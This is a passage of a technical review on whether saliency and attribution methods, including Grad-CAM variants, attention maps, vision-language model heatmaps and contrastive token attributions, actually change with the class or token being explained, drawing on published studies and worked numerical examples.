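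More active channels tend to make this worse. Suppose each weight is the sum of an amount both classes share and a random amount specific to one class. Over n active channels, the sum of the shared amounts grows in proportion to n, while the sum of the random amounts grows only with the square root of n, because they partly cancel. With 100 times as many channels, the difference between the classes is a tenth as large relative to what they share. Real weights aren't random, so this is only a tendency.

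We should also expect the Grad-CAM maps for the two likeliest classes to have much in common. In a network like ResNet-50, where only an averaging step and one linear layer follow the last convolution, the values of a class's map, before negative ones are set to zero, add up to the class's logit minus a constant. Two classes with high logits must therefore both draw heavily on the channels the photograph activates.

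Later variants compute the weights differently:

- Grad-CAM++ uses a weighted average of the positive gradients.
- LayerCAM gives every location in every channel its own weight, which is the positive part of the gradient there.
- Ablation-CAM switches off one channel at a time and measures how far the class's score falls.
- Score-CAM uses each channel as a mask over the photograph and measures the class's score for the masked photograph.

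All four still add up the same channels for every class.

### The two likeliest classes on four networks

In *CASE*, first posted in June 2025, Williamson, Ji and Dwyer measured the overlap. For each network, they sampled 1,000 validation photographs and kept the ones it classified correctly. They made two maps for each photograph, one for the most likely class and one for the second most likely, then computed their top-k overlap using the top 5% of pixels in each map.

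They then applied a one-sided Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which uses the ranks of the measurements to test whether their median is below a chosen value. The null hypothesis was a median overlap of at least 50%, a lenient threshold given that two random selections would share about 5%. A small p-value means that the overlap was usually below half. These are the p-values for networks trained on ImageNet, including the repair that they propose, which is also called CASE:

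| Method | ConvNeXt-Large | DenseNet-201 | ResNet-50 | VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.87 | <0.0001 | 1 | 1 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.018 | <0.0001 | 1 | <0.0001 |
| LayerCAM | <0.0001 | <0.0001 | 1 | 1 |
| Ablation-CAM | 1 | <0.0001 | 1 | 1 |
| Score-CAM | <0.0001 | <0.0001 | <0.0001 | 1 |
| CASE | <0.0001 | <0.0001 | <0.0001 | <0.0001 |

Grad-CAM and Ablation-CAM pass only on DenseNet. Because the test is one-sided, a p-value of 1 means that the overlap was mostly above 50%, which is worse than an inconclusive result.

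Score-CAM does best of the five existing methods, but some of its success may be accidental. In the example images, its maps for the two classes are sometimes identical and sometimes blank. A blank map has no top 5%, so the software must pick arbitrary pixels, which will rarely match those of another map.

The test is also coarse, because 5% of the image covers only about two and a half of the 49 locations in ResNet-50's last convolutional layer. The overlap therefore depends mostly on whether the two maps peak in the same place. In a photograph of one dog, the second most likely class is often a similar breed, so both maps may be correct to peak in the same place.

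### Why DenseNet looked better

Every method passed on DenseNet. To check that this wasn't luck, Williamson and his co-authors trained DenseNet-201 five more times on CIFAR-100, a set of tiny photographs in 100 classes, and every method passed each time. They don't report separate CIFAR-100 results for the other three networks.

The result reversed when they used the normalization layer just before the classifier instead of the final convolutional layer. Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, LayerCAM and Ablation-CAM now all had p-values of 1, and only Score-CAM and CASE still passed, as on ResNet.

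They attribute this to sparsity. The convolutional layer had fewer than 20 active channels per class on average, while the normalization layer typically had about 1,050. They conclude that the convolutional layer uses a small, selective set of features for each class.

A simpler explanation is that the last convolutional layer in DenseNet-201 is narrow. It outputs only 32 channels, which the network joins to 1,888 from earlier layers before normalizing them all. Fewer than 20 channels out of 32 is not obviously sparser than 1,050 out of 1,920. This explanation fits the argument that differences between classes get lost in large sums. It also means that the maps that passed leave out 98% of the channels the classifier reads. Someone could get class-sensitive Grad-CAM maps by choosing a layer that accounts for little of the decision.

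### Removing what the classes share

Nielsen and colleagues mention earlier extensions of Grad-CAM that explain why a network predicted one class rather than another. CASE does this by projection. It takes the three classes that the network most often confuses with the target and averages their gradients at the chosen layer to get a vector h. If g is the target's gradient, CASE replaces it with

g − (g·h / h·h) · h

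which is the part of g at right angles to h. The rest of the calculation is the same as before.

In the cat and dog example, if each animal is the other's only contrast class, the weights for "cat" change from (1, 0, 2) to (1, −0.8, 0.4). The maps become (2.2, 0) for "cat" and (0.4, 1.4) for "dog", so each now peaks on the correct animal.

But CASE's low overlap results partly from how it is calculated. If two gradients have cosine similarity s and CASE projects each away from the other, the results have cosine similarity −s. In the example, 0.8 becomes −0.8. The more alike two classes were, the more opposed their weights become, whether or not the network treats them as opposites. Averaging three contrast classes weakens this effect, but the second most likely class will often be one of the three. Passing the overlap test is therefore weaker evidence for CASE than for the other methods.

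Williamson and his co-authors also checked that some of the gradient remained after the projection. In all 4,774 maps, the remaining gradient was at least a ten-thousandth as long as the original. That rules out maps made of rounding error, but a map based on 1% of the gradient would pass. Using one, five or ten contrast classes instead of three made little difference.

Their other test covers the top 5% of pixels for the correct class and measures how far the network's confidence falls. On ConvNeXt, CASE did significantly better than Ablation-CAM and LayerCAM, and on DenseNet and ResNet there were no significant differences. VGG is the exception:

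| Method on VGG-19 | Overlap test | Mean fall in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| LayerCAM | Fails | 0.154 |
| Score-CAM | Fails | 0.147 |
| Ablation-CAM | Fails | 0.135 |
| Grad-CAM | Fails | 0.133 |
| CASE | Passes | 0.132 |
| Grad-CAM++ | Passes | 0.102 |

LayerCAM and Score-CAM are significantly better than CASE here, and the only two methods that tell the classes apart have the lowest scores. A method can tell classes apart and still score low because covering evidence that supports both "terrier" and "poodle" may not change which of the two is likelier, but it makes both less likely compared with the hundreds of other classes. A user needs one map to learn why the network chose "terrier" over "poodle" and a different map to learn what made it detect a dog.

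### Attention has no place for a class

A vision transformer cuts the photograph into patches, turns each patch into a token and adds a class token, whose final activation goes to the classifier. In each layer, every token takes in a weighted average of information from the others. These attention weights are never negative and add up to 1 for each token. Each layer has several sets of these weights, called heads.

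A raw attention map shows how much weight the class token gives to each patch, usually in the last layer. Attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema introduced in 2020, estimates how information flows through the whole network. It averages each layer's attention matrix with the identity matrix to represent the skip connections, then multiplies the resulting matrices.

Maps built only from attention weights, such as rollout, don't use class logits. The network computes these weights before the classifier scores any class, so the maps for "cat" and "dog" are identical. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) call rollout class-agnostic for this reason in *Grad-ECLIP*. Such a map may still show reasonably well where information went, but it can't show the evidence for one class in particular.

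Chefer and colleagues added the class in 2021. In the more general of their two methods, each attention weight is multiplied by the gradient of the chosen logit with respect to that weight. The method then drops negative products, averages over the heads to get a matrix E for each layer, and updates a running relevance matrix R, which starts as the identity:

R ← R + E·R

Suppose the class token's attention weights are 0.1 on a cat, 0.1 on a dog and 0.8 on an empty patch of sky. Raw attention highlights the sky for every class. If the gradients for "cat" are 3, −1 and 0.1, multiplying them by the weights gives 0.3, −0.1 and 0.08. The negative product is set to 0, and the map highlights the cat. If the gradients for "dog" are −1, 3 and 0.1, the map highlights the dog.

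As in Grad-CAM, the choice of class only reweights values that are the same for every class. Maps for two classes can differ, but they will look alike if both classes have positive gradients at the same patches. Like Guided Backpropagation, the method also discards evidence against a class.

### Text in place of a class

CLIP scores how well a text matches an image. One encoder turns the image into a vector, another does the same for the text, and the score is the cosine similarity of the two. The image encoder does not take the text as input, so the text vector acts like one class's row of weights in an ordinary classifier. Zhao and colleagues build heatmaps for CLIP from the gradient of this score. In their method, the text affects the weight of each channel, but the weight of each location comes from attention and is the same for every text.

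Most published evidence on whether CLIP's maps follow the text consists of example images. *Attention Prompting on Image for Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) compares two kinds of map. The map made from the class token moves between a blanket and a computer as the query changes. The map made from the patch tokens hardly changes, so the blanket and a chair stay bright when the query is about the computer. *Adapting Vision-Language Models from Iconic to Inclusive for Multi-Label Recognition Without Labels* (2026) includes a photograph in which CLIP's map for "cat" also covers a dog.

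A map can also depend on the text but match it too loosely. In *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?* (2025), the text is "a green square" and the image contains a red square and a green circle. The map highlights both shapes, which a user could easily take as a sign that CLIP had found a green square.

### Changing the question

Unlike CLIP, vision-language models that write answers take the question as part of their input. Changing the question changes the activations of every later token, so even raw attention from the answer to the image can change.

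The most direct measurement is by Vu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *VisionQ*. They compared attention maps on 200 images from GQA, a collection of questions about photographs, and included both a change that shouldn't matter and a change that should matter a great deal:

| What changed | Overlap of the attention maps |
|---|---|
| Only the wording of the question | 76–78% |
| The question itself | 27–29% |
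| The image | 17–22% |

The overlap for a new question is much closer to the overlap for a new image than to the overlap for a paraphrase. So these maps depend on what the user asks, and asking a different question changes them far more than rewording the same one.

The same study has a case where the maps barely change. Its main subject is models that judge the outputs of computer vision methods, such as depth maps or edited photographs, on a named criterion like sharpness. When only the criterion changed, the attention maps overlapped by 67–71%, almost as much as for a paraphrase. The judges' answers suggest why. Vu and colleagues replaced the criterion with "Which output is better overall?" and six judges kept 86–97% of their accuracy. If a model mostly ignores the criterion, an accurate map should hardly change with it. (The evidence is incomplete, because the correct answer was always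 the output that a paper's authors had claimed was best, usually their own. They did not test criteria that favour different outputs of the same comparison.)

Part of an attention map does not depend on the question. *See What You Are Told* (2025) describes visual attention sinks, which are image tokens in fixed places that receive high attention from every text token, whatever the text. One remedy is to divide the map for a question by the map for a generic request, as *MVI-Bench* (2025) does with "Write a general description of the image."

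*Focusing by Contrastive Attention* (2025) tests a similar idea on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Over 500 images, attention was close to uniform under a generic instruction, with a mean KL divergence from uniform of 0.147, compared with 0.812 under a specific question. Using the generic map to correct the specific one raised the model's accuracy on questions about text in images from 75.0% to 78.4% with subtraction and to 82.0% with a multiplicative correction. This gain is better evidence than a cleaner picture because it shows that the corrected map contains information the model can use.

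### Maps that move to the wrong place

An attention map that changes with the question can still be a poor guide to the answer. *AnswerMap* (2026) tests this by asking Qwen3-VL-4B to point at an object described by a phrase, then checking whether a heatmap is high at the point the model chose. The score is the probability that the heatmap ranks that point above a random one, so 0.5 is chance level. A second test covers up the eighth of the image where the heatmap is highest and counts how many correct answers change.

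| Method | Score at the model's own point | Answers changed, text in images | Answers changed, GQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, best layer | 0.380 | 18.8% | 3.0% |
| Attention rollout | 0.457 | 9.5% | 3.4% |
| Chefer and colleagues' method | 0.656 | 36.8% | 17.1% |
| AnswerMap | 0.824 | 53.4% | 22.4% |
| Random | 0.486 | 8.2% | 4.5% |

On GQA, covering the region with the most attention changed fewer answers than covering a random region. Adding the gradient of the answer helps a lot, as the theory suggests. Neither test changes the question, so they only complement the overlap figures from Vu and colleagues.

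AnswerMap asks the question in every measurement. It cuts the image into eight rows and eight columns, shows the model one strip at a time, and asks whether the object is in that strip. It then multiplies the row and column probabilities to get an 8 × 8 map. On a blank image the score falls to exactly 0.5, as it should. But the map may not show how the model reached its answer from the whole image, because the model is answering a new question about each strip.

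### One map for each word of a caption

When a model writes a caption, a user may want a separate map for each word. In *Token Activation Map to Visually Explain Multimodal LLMs*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) start by multiplying the final activations of the image tokens by the output weights for the chosen word. The image activations are the same for every word in the caption, so the maps share Grad-CAM's weakness. In one of their examples, the map for "fork" also highlights the plate, which the caption had already mentioned. Across random pairs of words, more closely related words had more similar maps.

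Their method, TAM, subtracts a weighted average of the maps for earlier words, scaled by least squares, then filters out noise and drops negative values. The subtraction is the same projection that CASE uses, applied to finished maps instead of gradients.

Wahba, Iyengar and colleagues (2026), in *WISH*, tested how much such maps differ between words like "a" and "on" that introduce different objects. For the "a" in "a horse", they covered the region that its map highlights and measured how far the probability of "horse" fell. They then subtracted the average fall when they instead covered the regions for the other introducing words in the caption. The resulting score is zero if every word has the same map.

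Over 2,984 nouns and six models, TAM scored 0.16 and DEX-AR, which combines attention gradients from all layers and heads, scored 0.12. Raw attention scored 0.34, Grad-CAM scored 0.35, and Wahba and colleagues' own method, which selects the most influential attention heads for each word, scored 0.52. They attribute the two low scores to maps that change little between words. For TAM this is partly by design, because Li and colleagues assume that words like "a" refer to nothing visible and count a nearly empty map for them as correct. The higher scores are evidence against that assumption, because they suggest that a model writing "a" is already using the part of the image that shows the horse.

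## When is it right for two questions to get the same answer?

A heatmap that stays the same when the class being explained changes can be correct. If a network uses the same pixels to score two classes, a faithful method has to return the same map for both. Low query sensitivity is therefore a fault only when the right answers differ, and someone has to work out how much they differ before judging the method faulty.

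### Cases where the maps should agree

The two-class classifier from the first section is the simplest case. The gradient maps for its two probabilities have equal magnitudes and opposite signs, so if they look identical, it is only because the display omits the signs.

Some classes mean nearly the same thing. ImageNet has separate classes for "sunglass" and "sunglasses", and a network trained on those labels has little basis for telling them apart, so the maps for the two classes should be almost identical. Subtracting one map from the other would leave almost nothing, and rescaling the difference for display would produce a bright image of noise.

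A photograph of one object often supports several classes, such as two similar breeds of dog. Sixt and colleagues note that each image in MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR and ImageNet has a single object class, and they think this helped methods that are insensitive to class go unnoticed. They also say this insensitivity may do little harm in some uses. Alzheimer's disease affects the whole brain, so a brain scan has no competing object for a map to highlight by mistake.

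The hardest case is evidence the model actually uses for both classes, such as fur for "cat" and "dog". Fur can strongly affect both scores without affecting the choice between the two classes.

### Ten points that change nothing

Take a linear classifier with three inputs, all equal to 1, and two classes. The weights are (10, 1, 0) for "cat" and (10, 0, 1) for "dog". Gradient times input gives the maps (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1). Their dot product is 100 and each has length √101, so their cosine similarity is 100/101, or 0.99. By that measure, the maps barely depend on the class.

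If we remove the 10 from both sets of weights, the two logits fall from 11 to 1. For any other input, they also fall by equal amounts, so every probability stays the same. But the maps become (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), with a cosine similarity of 0. The two classifiers make the same predictions with the same confidence, yet comparing their maps leads to opposite conclusions about the method. Only the difference between the maps, (0, 1, −1), is the same for both classifiers.

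This works because adding an amount t to every logit multiplies each exp(S(k)) in the softmax by exp(t), which then cancels. The amount can depend on the input in any way. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that adding any function g(x) to all the logits therefore adds the gradient of g to every logit's gradient without changing any prediction or the training loss. They conclude that individual logits and their gradients are "meaningless on their own".

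In *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, Lerma and Lucas (2023) modified VGG-19 by adding up the activations in the top-left corner of the last pooling layer, multiplying the sum by 10, and adding the result to every logit. The network's probabilities did not change, and neither did Grad-CAM maps of those probabilities. Grad-CAM maps of the logits, however, now highlighted the top-left corner for both "soccer ball" and "maze", and did so again on a photograph of a dog. These maps described the new logits correctly, but the logits were no longer a good quantity to explain, because they all included a term that had no effect on the probabilities.

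### Would training produce such a term?

Training would not remove the term shared by all the logits, because the loss does not depend on it, and Lerma and Lucas think the problem could arise by accident. But there is a reason to expect the term to stay small. Each training step corrects a logit in proportion to the class's probability minus its target, which is 1 for the right class and 0 for the others. These corrections add up to zero over all the classes, so under plain gradient descent the sum of the last layer's weight rows never changes, and weight decay can only shrink it. If the weights started small, the average logit stays small, so each logit roughly measures the evidence for its class relative to the average class.

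If that is right, most of what "cat" and "dog" share in an ImageNet classifier is evidence for both of them over "teapot" and hundreds of other classes. It affects the probabilities and is not arbitrary. The argument is only approximate for optimizers such as Adam, which rescale each weight's update separately.

Srinivas and Fleuret have a different explanation for why logit gradients look sensible when they could have been anything. One can read a logit as the logarithm of how likely the image is, given the class, up to a constant. Its gradient then describes what images of that class look like rather than what separates the class from others. To test this, they trained 18-layer networks on CIFAR-100 with penalties that made this implicit model of images better or worse. Improving it lowered accuracy from 78.0% to 72.2%, but made the gradients better at identifying pixels that didn't matter.

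Those gradients were also better at finding the pixels that were unimportant to the original network than its own gradients were. That should worry anyone who uses such maps to study one particular model. A map that works better when it comes from a different network probably reflects what cats look like as much as how the classifier works.

### Logit, probability or difference

If the example also has a third class, "car", whose weights are all zero, the logits are 11, 11 and 0, and the probability of "car" is about 0.000008. The baseline for integrated gradients is three zeros, which gives each class a probability of one third.

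| What the map explains | Map for "cat" | Map for "dog" | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| The logit | (10, 1, 0) | (10, 0, 1) | 0.99 |
| The logit minus that of "car" | (10, 1, 0) | (10, 0, 1) | 0.99 |
| The logit minus that of the other animal | (0, 1, −1) | (0, −1, 1) | −1 |
| The probability, by gradient times input | (0.00004, 0.25, −0.25) | (0.00004, −0.25, 0.25) | −1 |
| The probability, by integrated gradients | (0.15, 0.25, −0.23) | (0.15, −0.23, 0.25) | −0.67 |

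Setting the shared input to zero now raises the probability of "car" to 0.16 and lowers that of "cat" from 0.50 to 0.42. So 0.99 is the correct similarity between "why cat rather than car?" and "why dog rather than car?", although the same number was a coincidence of the weights when there were only two classes.

The rows for the probability disagree about the shared input, and the formula for the gradient explains why. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, derive it. Rearranged, with p(k) for the probability of class k, it is

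∇p(c) = p(c) · Σ over k of p(k) · (∇S(c) − ∇S(k))

A probability map is thus already a sum of comparisons, with each rival weighted by its own probability. "Car" has almost no weight at this input, so evidence against it almost disappears. Integrated gradients also cover inputs near the baseline, where "car" still has substantial probability, so they recover the shared evidence. The formula also guarantees some query sensitivity, because probabilities add up to 1. Their gradient maps therefore add up to zero over all classes and can't all be alike unless they are all blank.

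Maps that explain probabilities go blank when the network is very confident, because every rival then has a tiny weight. Lerma and Lucas generally prefer probabilities, but for this reason they make an exception for Grad-CAM, which may do better with logits. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) reports the reverse from its tests, in which methods of the Grad-CAM family did better with probabilities and integration-based methods did better with logits. The algebra shows what each map means, but it can't predict which will score higher on a benchmark. The benchmark paper also criticizes attribution methods for often not making clear whether they explain probabilities or logits.

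Using probabilities is not a complete defence either. Srinivas and Fleuret note that adding a tiny, very rapid ripple to the loss barely changes its value but can change its gradient by any amount.

### Why this rather than that?

An answer to "why this output rather than that one?" is a contrastive explanation. The idea comes from philosophy, where Peter Lipton's *Contrastive Explanation* (1990) is a standard source. It starts from the view that we explain something by giving its cause, but everything has many causes. Lipton's *Making a Difference* uses the example of a famine in India. A peasant blames the drought, while someone at the World Health Organization blames the government for not storing enough food. Both can be right, because the drought explains why the famine came this year rather than in other years, and the lack of reserves explains why it came to India rather than to other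 countries. The event being explained is called the fact, and the alternative is called the foil.

On Lipton's account, a cause explains why one thing happened (the fact) rather than another (the foil) if it made the difference between them, which usually means that the fact had such a cause and the foil had no counterpart to it. Changing the foil can spoil an explanation. High altitude may explain why Johnson rather than Christie won a race, but not why Johnson rather than Williams won, if Williams also runs well at altitude. Lipton therefore rejects the simpler idea that we explain the fact by itself and then observe that it ruled out the foil. But different questions can have the same answer on this account too. If Johnson was the only one of the three who took steroids, that explains his win over both Christie and Williams.

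Lipton admits that it is hard to say in general what counts as a counterpart. A classifier makes this easier, because the same activations feed every logit and one can compare their weights one by one. Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability*, do this in the space of a text classifier's final activations. If h is the activation and w(fact) and w(foil) are the two classes' rows of weights, they define u = w(fact) − w(foil) and replace h with its projection onto u:

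(u·h / u·u) · u

Any direction at right angles to u adds equally to both logits, so the projection discards it. In the two-class example, suppose the activation is (1, 2, 1), which gives logits of 12 for "cat" and 11 for "dog". Since u is (0, 1, −1), the projection is (0, 0.5, −0.5). The logits become 0.5 and −0.5, so "cat" still leads by 1, and the 10 that both logits shared is gone.

One test used a model that reads short biographies and predicts one of 27 professions. It measured the probability of the predicted profession (the fact) as a share of the combined probability of that profession and an alternative (the foil). When the model had predicted "paralegal", masking names and pronouns lowered this share by 10.5 percentage points against "attorney", 1.2 against "accountant" and 0.02 against "composer". About 90% of the paralegals in the data are women, while most of the attorneys are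 men. Someone who asked only "why paralegal?" could learn that gender mattered, but not that it mattered mainly for keeping women out of the "attorney" class.

Jacovi and colleagues found that, in examples where a model misjudged whether one sentence follows from another, the ordinary explanation usually matched one of the contrastive ones. An explanation may have an implicit foil even when none is stated.

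Eberle, Chalkidis and colleagues (2023), in *Rather a Nurse than a Physician*, found that asking a contrastive question often makes little difference. On two-class sentiment tasks, contrastive and ordinary attributions had a correlation above 0.99. They suggest that with only one alternative, the ordinary attribution is already a comparison with it. Having two classes doesn't guarantee this, since an ordinary attribution of (10, 1, 0) and a contrastive one of (0, 1, −1) have a cosine similarity of only 0.07. But we would expect the two attributions to be similar if training leaves little that both logits share.

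They also asked people to highlight the words that justified each label in biographies from five medical occupations. People marked about eight words for "why a nurse?" and four for "why a nurse rather than a physician?", but the model's two kinds of attribution matched both sets of highlights about equally well. Some of that similarity is surely correct, because words like "dental" appeared in every dentist's biography in the sample and set a dentist apart from all four alternatives.

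### The case against sanity checks

The weight-randomization test of Adebayo and colleagues assumes that maps from a trained and a random network ought to differ. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of task can make this assumption false. An MNIST picture contains only a digit. The map from a random network that responds to strokes will highlight that digit, and so will the map from a trained network, because the digit is the correct thing to highlight. In causal terms, the task is a confounder because it determines both what the network learns and which pictures the test uses.

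Yona and Greenfeld built tasks in which only part of each image determines the right answer. In one, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit, then trained one network to name the digit and another to name the addition. In another, they put two small ImageNet photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and fine-tuned a network to name whichever came from a fixed group of five classes. Guided Backpropagation, which had failed the original test, now highlighted the correct object for the fine-tuned network and both objects for a random network. The plain gradient did the same. Yona and Greenfeld accept that a map should depend on the model, but they think the test may be too weak to choose between methods. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) cites their work to support the wider point that a sanity check can't validate a method independently of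 the task.

This is good evidence that Guided Backpropagation depends on what a network has learned, but not that it depends on the class. The networks in the digit experiment differ in all their layers, and a network trained only to recognize rectangles can learn to filter out digits long before the last layer. In the espresso experiment, no class referred to the baboon. A harder test would be to train one network to name both objects and then change only which logit is explained.

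Binder and colleagues also randomized a single late layer of a ResNet-34. They found that the network's 1,000 logits before and after were clearly correlated, because its skip connections carry much of the signal past the randomized layer. A faithful map should therefore stay much the same.

They also prove a bound that supports their claim about strongly active regions. Suppose every activation in one group is at least ten times as large as every activation in another group of the same size. With random weights, the chance that the small activations outweigh a positive contribution from the large ones at a neuron is at most about 3%. Something similar should hold when the class changes, because two classes are two rows of weights applied to the same activations. A very active region will usually matter to both classes, although it may count for one and against the other, which an unsigned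 map would hide.

### How different should the outputs be?

One standard that meets these objections is that the outputs for two queries should differ about as much as the model's use of the input differs between them. One can estimate that use by removing each part of the input in turn and recording the change in the quantity being queried. In the three-class example, the changes are (10, 1, 0) for "cat rather than car" and (10, 0, 1) for "dog rather than car", so the maps for those queries should be similar. For "cat rather than dog" and "dog rather than cat", the changes are (0, 1, −1) and (0, −1, 1), so the signed maps should differ substantially.

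The query has to include the score as well as the class. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that three common tests of faithfulness can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. They argue that the choice between tests depends partly on what people take the explanation to claim about the model. Even within one test, changing the score can reverse the order. Comprehensiveness measures how far the score falls when we delete the parts an explanation picks out. In the two-class version of the example, deleting the first input lowers the logit of "cat" by 10 but doesn't change its probability. Deleting the second lowers the logit by only 1, but the probability drops from 0.50 to 0.27.

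Deletion gives only a rough estimate of what a model uses. An image with a hole in it is unlike the training data, so the network may respond to the hole itself. Deleting one part at a time also misses redundant evidence. If a network can recognize a cat from either ear, covering one ear doesn't change the output, so the estimate for each ear is zero.

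## Do token attributions in language models depend on the token being explained?

It depends on the method. An attribution computed from a candidate token's logit can change when the candidate changes, while one computed only from attention weights cannot. It is less clear how much the logit-based attributions change. The best-known evidence, from 2022, is that attributions for GPT-2 often gave the highest score to the word just before the prediction. Recent work has mostly tested other things.

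### Where the target token enters

A language model converts each input token into a vector called an embedding and passes these vectors through its layers, which produce a final activation y at the last position. Every token k in the vocabulary has its own row of output weights w(k), and its logit is w(k)·y. The query is the target token, which can be any token k, including one the model didn't choose.

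Three common methods (gradient times input, integrated gradients and ablation) give input token i the score w(k)·c(i), where the vector c(i) describes how token i affects y. The first two work as they do for images, with the token's embedding in place of the pixels. Ablation, also called erasure, reruns the model with the token's embedding set to zero and takes the difference in y.

The vectors c(i) are the same for every target token. The target only reweights them, much as the class reweights a fixed set of channels in Grad-CAM. Two candidate tokens with similar output weights will therefore get similar attributions.

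Raw attention weights don't involve w(k), so they are identical for every candidate token, as they are for every class in a vision transformer. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) says that researchers generally consider these weights unfaithful as explanations.

### Why "barking" rather than "crying"?

GPT-2 continues "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022) argues that plain attributions usually give the highest score to the token just before the prediction, here "from". That token matters because it calls for a verb ending in "-ing", but it doesn't explain why the model predicted "barking" rather than "crying".

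Their solution is to explain the difference between two logits. For gradient times input and erasure, the contrastive score of token i is

(w(target) − w(foil)) · c(i)

where the foil is the alternative token. For gradient norms, which measure only the size of the gradient, they subtract the two gradients before taking the norm.

Suppose y has two coordinates, one for "-ing" verbs and one for dog noises. Let c be (1, 2) for "dog" and (5, 0) for "from", and let the output weights be (1, 1) for "barking", (1, 0) for "crying" and (0, 1) for "bark".

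| What the attribution explains | Score of "dog" | Score of "from" |
|---|---|---|
| "barking" | 3 | 5 |
| "crying" | 1 | 5 |
| "bark" | 2 | 0 |
| "barking" rather than "crying" | 2 | 0 |
| "barking" rather than "bark" | 1 | 5 |

The attributions for "barking" and "crying" both peak on "from", and both are correct. In the actual GPT-2 example, contrasting "barking" with "crying" moves the weight to "dog", and contrasting it with "walking" moves the weight to "stop".

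Yin and Neubig don't count how often the preceding token comes first, and they never compare plain attributions for two different targets. However, another of their experiments gives indirect evidence on whether plain attributions depend on the target. They fixed a target word, computed contrastive attributions against 10,000 foils, and grouped the foils whose attributions were similar. When the target was "he", one group contained "she", "her", "herself" and "hers". For gradient times input, each contrastive attribution is the target's plain attribution minus the foil's. Since the target was fixed, foils with similar contrastive attributions also have similar plain attributions, apart from any rescaling. So the plain attributions must have differed between foils in a way that follows grammar, although the differences could have been small.

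### The grammatical test

Yin and Neubig also tested whether attributions identify the word that determines which form is grammatical. They used BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs in which only one sentence is grammatical. In "Many teenagers were helping themselves", for example, the evidence for "themselves" over "herself" is "teenagers". They used simple rules to mark the evidence in each sentence. They scored the attributions by mean reciprocal rank, which is the average of 1 divided by the rank of the highest-ranked evidence word. A score of 1 means that an evidence word always ranked first.

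These are some of the results for gradient times input. Distance is the average number of tokens between the evidence and the prediction, and the random column is for GPT-2.

| Grammatical point | Distance | Random | GPT-2, plain | GPT-2, contrastive | GPT-Neo, plain | GPT-Neo, contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender of a pronoun | 2.94 | 0.72 | 0.47 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| Verb agreement past a distracting noun | 3.94 | 0.49 | 0.37 | 0.63 | 0.43 | 0.59 |
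| "This" or "these" before a noun | 1.00 | 0.45 | 0.98 | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.37 |
| Verb agreement with a regular plural | 1.13 | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.88 |

In GPT-2, the contrast helped on seven of the eleven grammatical points with published scores. In all seven, the evidence was on average at least two tokens back. The contrast hurt on the other four, where the evidence was nearly always the preceding word. We would expect this pattern if plain attributions favour the preceding word whether or not it is the evidence. The score of 0.98 in the third row is possible only if the preceding word ranked first in at least 96% of sentences.

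GPT-Neo is an exception. In the same row, its plain attributions ranked the preceding word lower than random scores did. Contrastive gradient times input did worse than the plain version on eight of the eleven points, while contrastive erasure did better than plain erasure on nine. Contrastive attributions do have an overall advantage, but the claim about the preceding token seems to depend on the model and the method.

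### Predicting what the model will say

Ten graduate students in machine learning guessed which of two words GPT-2 had preferred, giving 4,000 answers in all. They were right 61.4% of the time without an explanation, 64.0% with gradient times input, and 65.6% with its contrastive version. With erasure they were right 63.1% of the time, and with contrastive erasure 64.6%.

The contrast raised the students' accuracy by about 1.5 percentage points, with a p-value of 0.050. When GPT-2's prediction was wrong, the students never did better than 52.3% with any explanation, which is close to guessing. Their opinion of erasure improved much more than their accuracy. They called 46.5% of the plain erasure explanations useful, compared with 64.9% of the contrastive ones.

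The later study by Eberle and colleagues found almost no difference on two-class tasks, but it also covered models fine-tuned to choose between five medical occupations or eight classes of animal. On these tasks, the rank correlation between plain and contrastive attributions was 0.88 to 0.99 in RoBERTa, 0.70 to 0.86 in GPT-2 and 0.38 to 0.79 in T5. RoBERTa and GPT-2 had a classification layer, while T5 wrote the label as text. Eberle and colleagues conclude that contrastive explanations are especially useful for generative models.

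These correlations don't measure query sensitivity, because they can be equally high whether the target's and foil's plain attributions have the same pattern or opposite signs. If the target's attribution is (4, 2, 0), a foil attribution of (2, 1, 0) gives a contrastive attribution of (2, 1, 0), and a foil attribution of (−4, −2, 0) gives (8, 4, 0). Both contrastive attributions correlate perfectly with the target's.

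### Explaining the whole distribution

A user may not want to explain any particular token. In a translation, several next words may be equally good, and the choice among them is arbitrary. Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian Scopes*, handle this by replacing w(k) with another vector v. If J(i) is the matrix of derivatives of y with respect to token i's embedding, the token's influence is the length of vᵀJ(i). There are three versions:

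- Semantic Scope sets v to the target's output weights, so it explains one logit.
- Fisher Scope sets v to the direction in which a small change to y would most alter the output distribution, as measured by KL divergence.
- Temperature Scope sets v to the direction of y itself. The length of y controls how sharply the probabilities peak, so this version explains the model's confidence.

Fisher Scope and Temperature Scope don't use a target token, so their attributions are identical whichever token is being explained. This is appropriate because neither method is meant to explain a particular token. Unlike Semantic Scope, they are also unaffected by adding the same vector to every row of the output weights, which changes the logits but not the probabilities.

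Semantic Scope's attributions can change with the token being explained. On a prompt about a person's politics, LLaMA-3.2 1B's logit for "liberal" depended most on "Columbia", and its logit for "conservative" depended most on "the South". This is only one example, but it is the kind of change one would hope to see. However, the scores have no sign, so a word that raises one logit and lowers the other by the same amount gets the same score for both.

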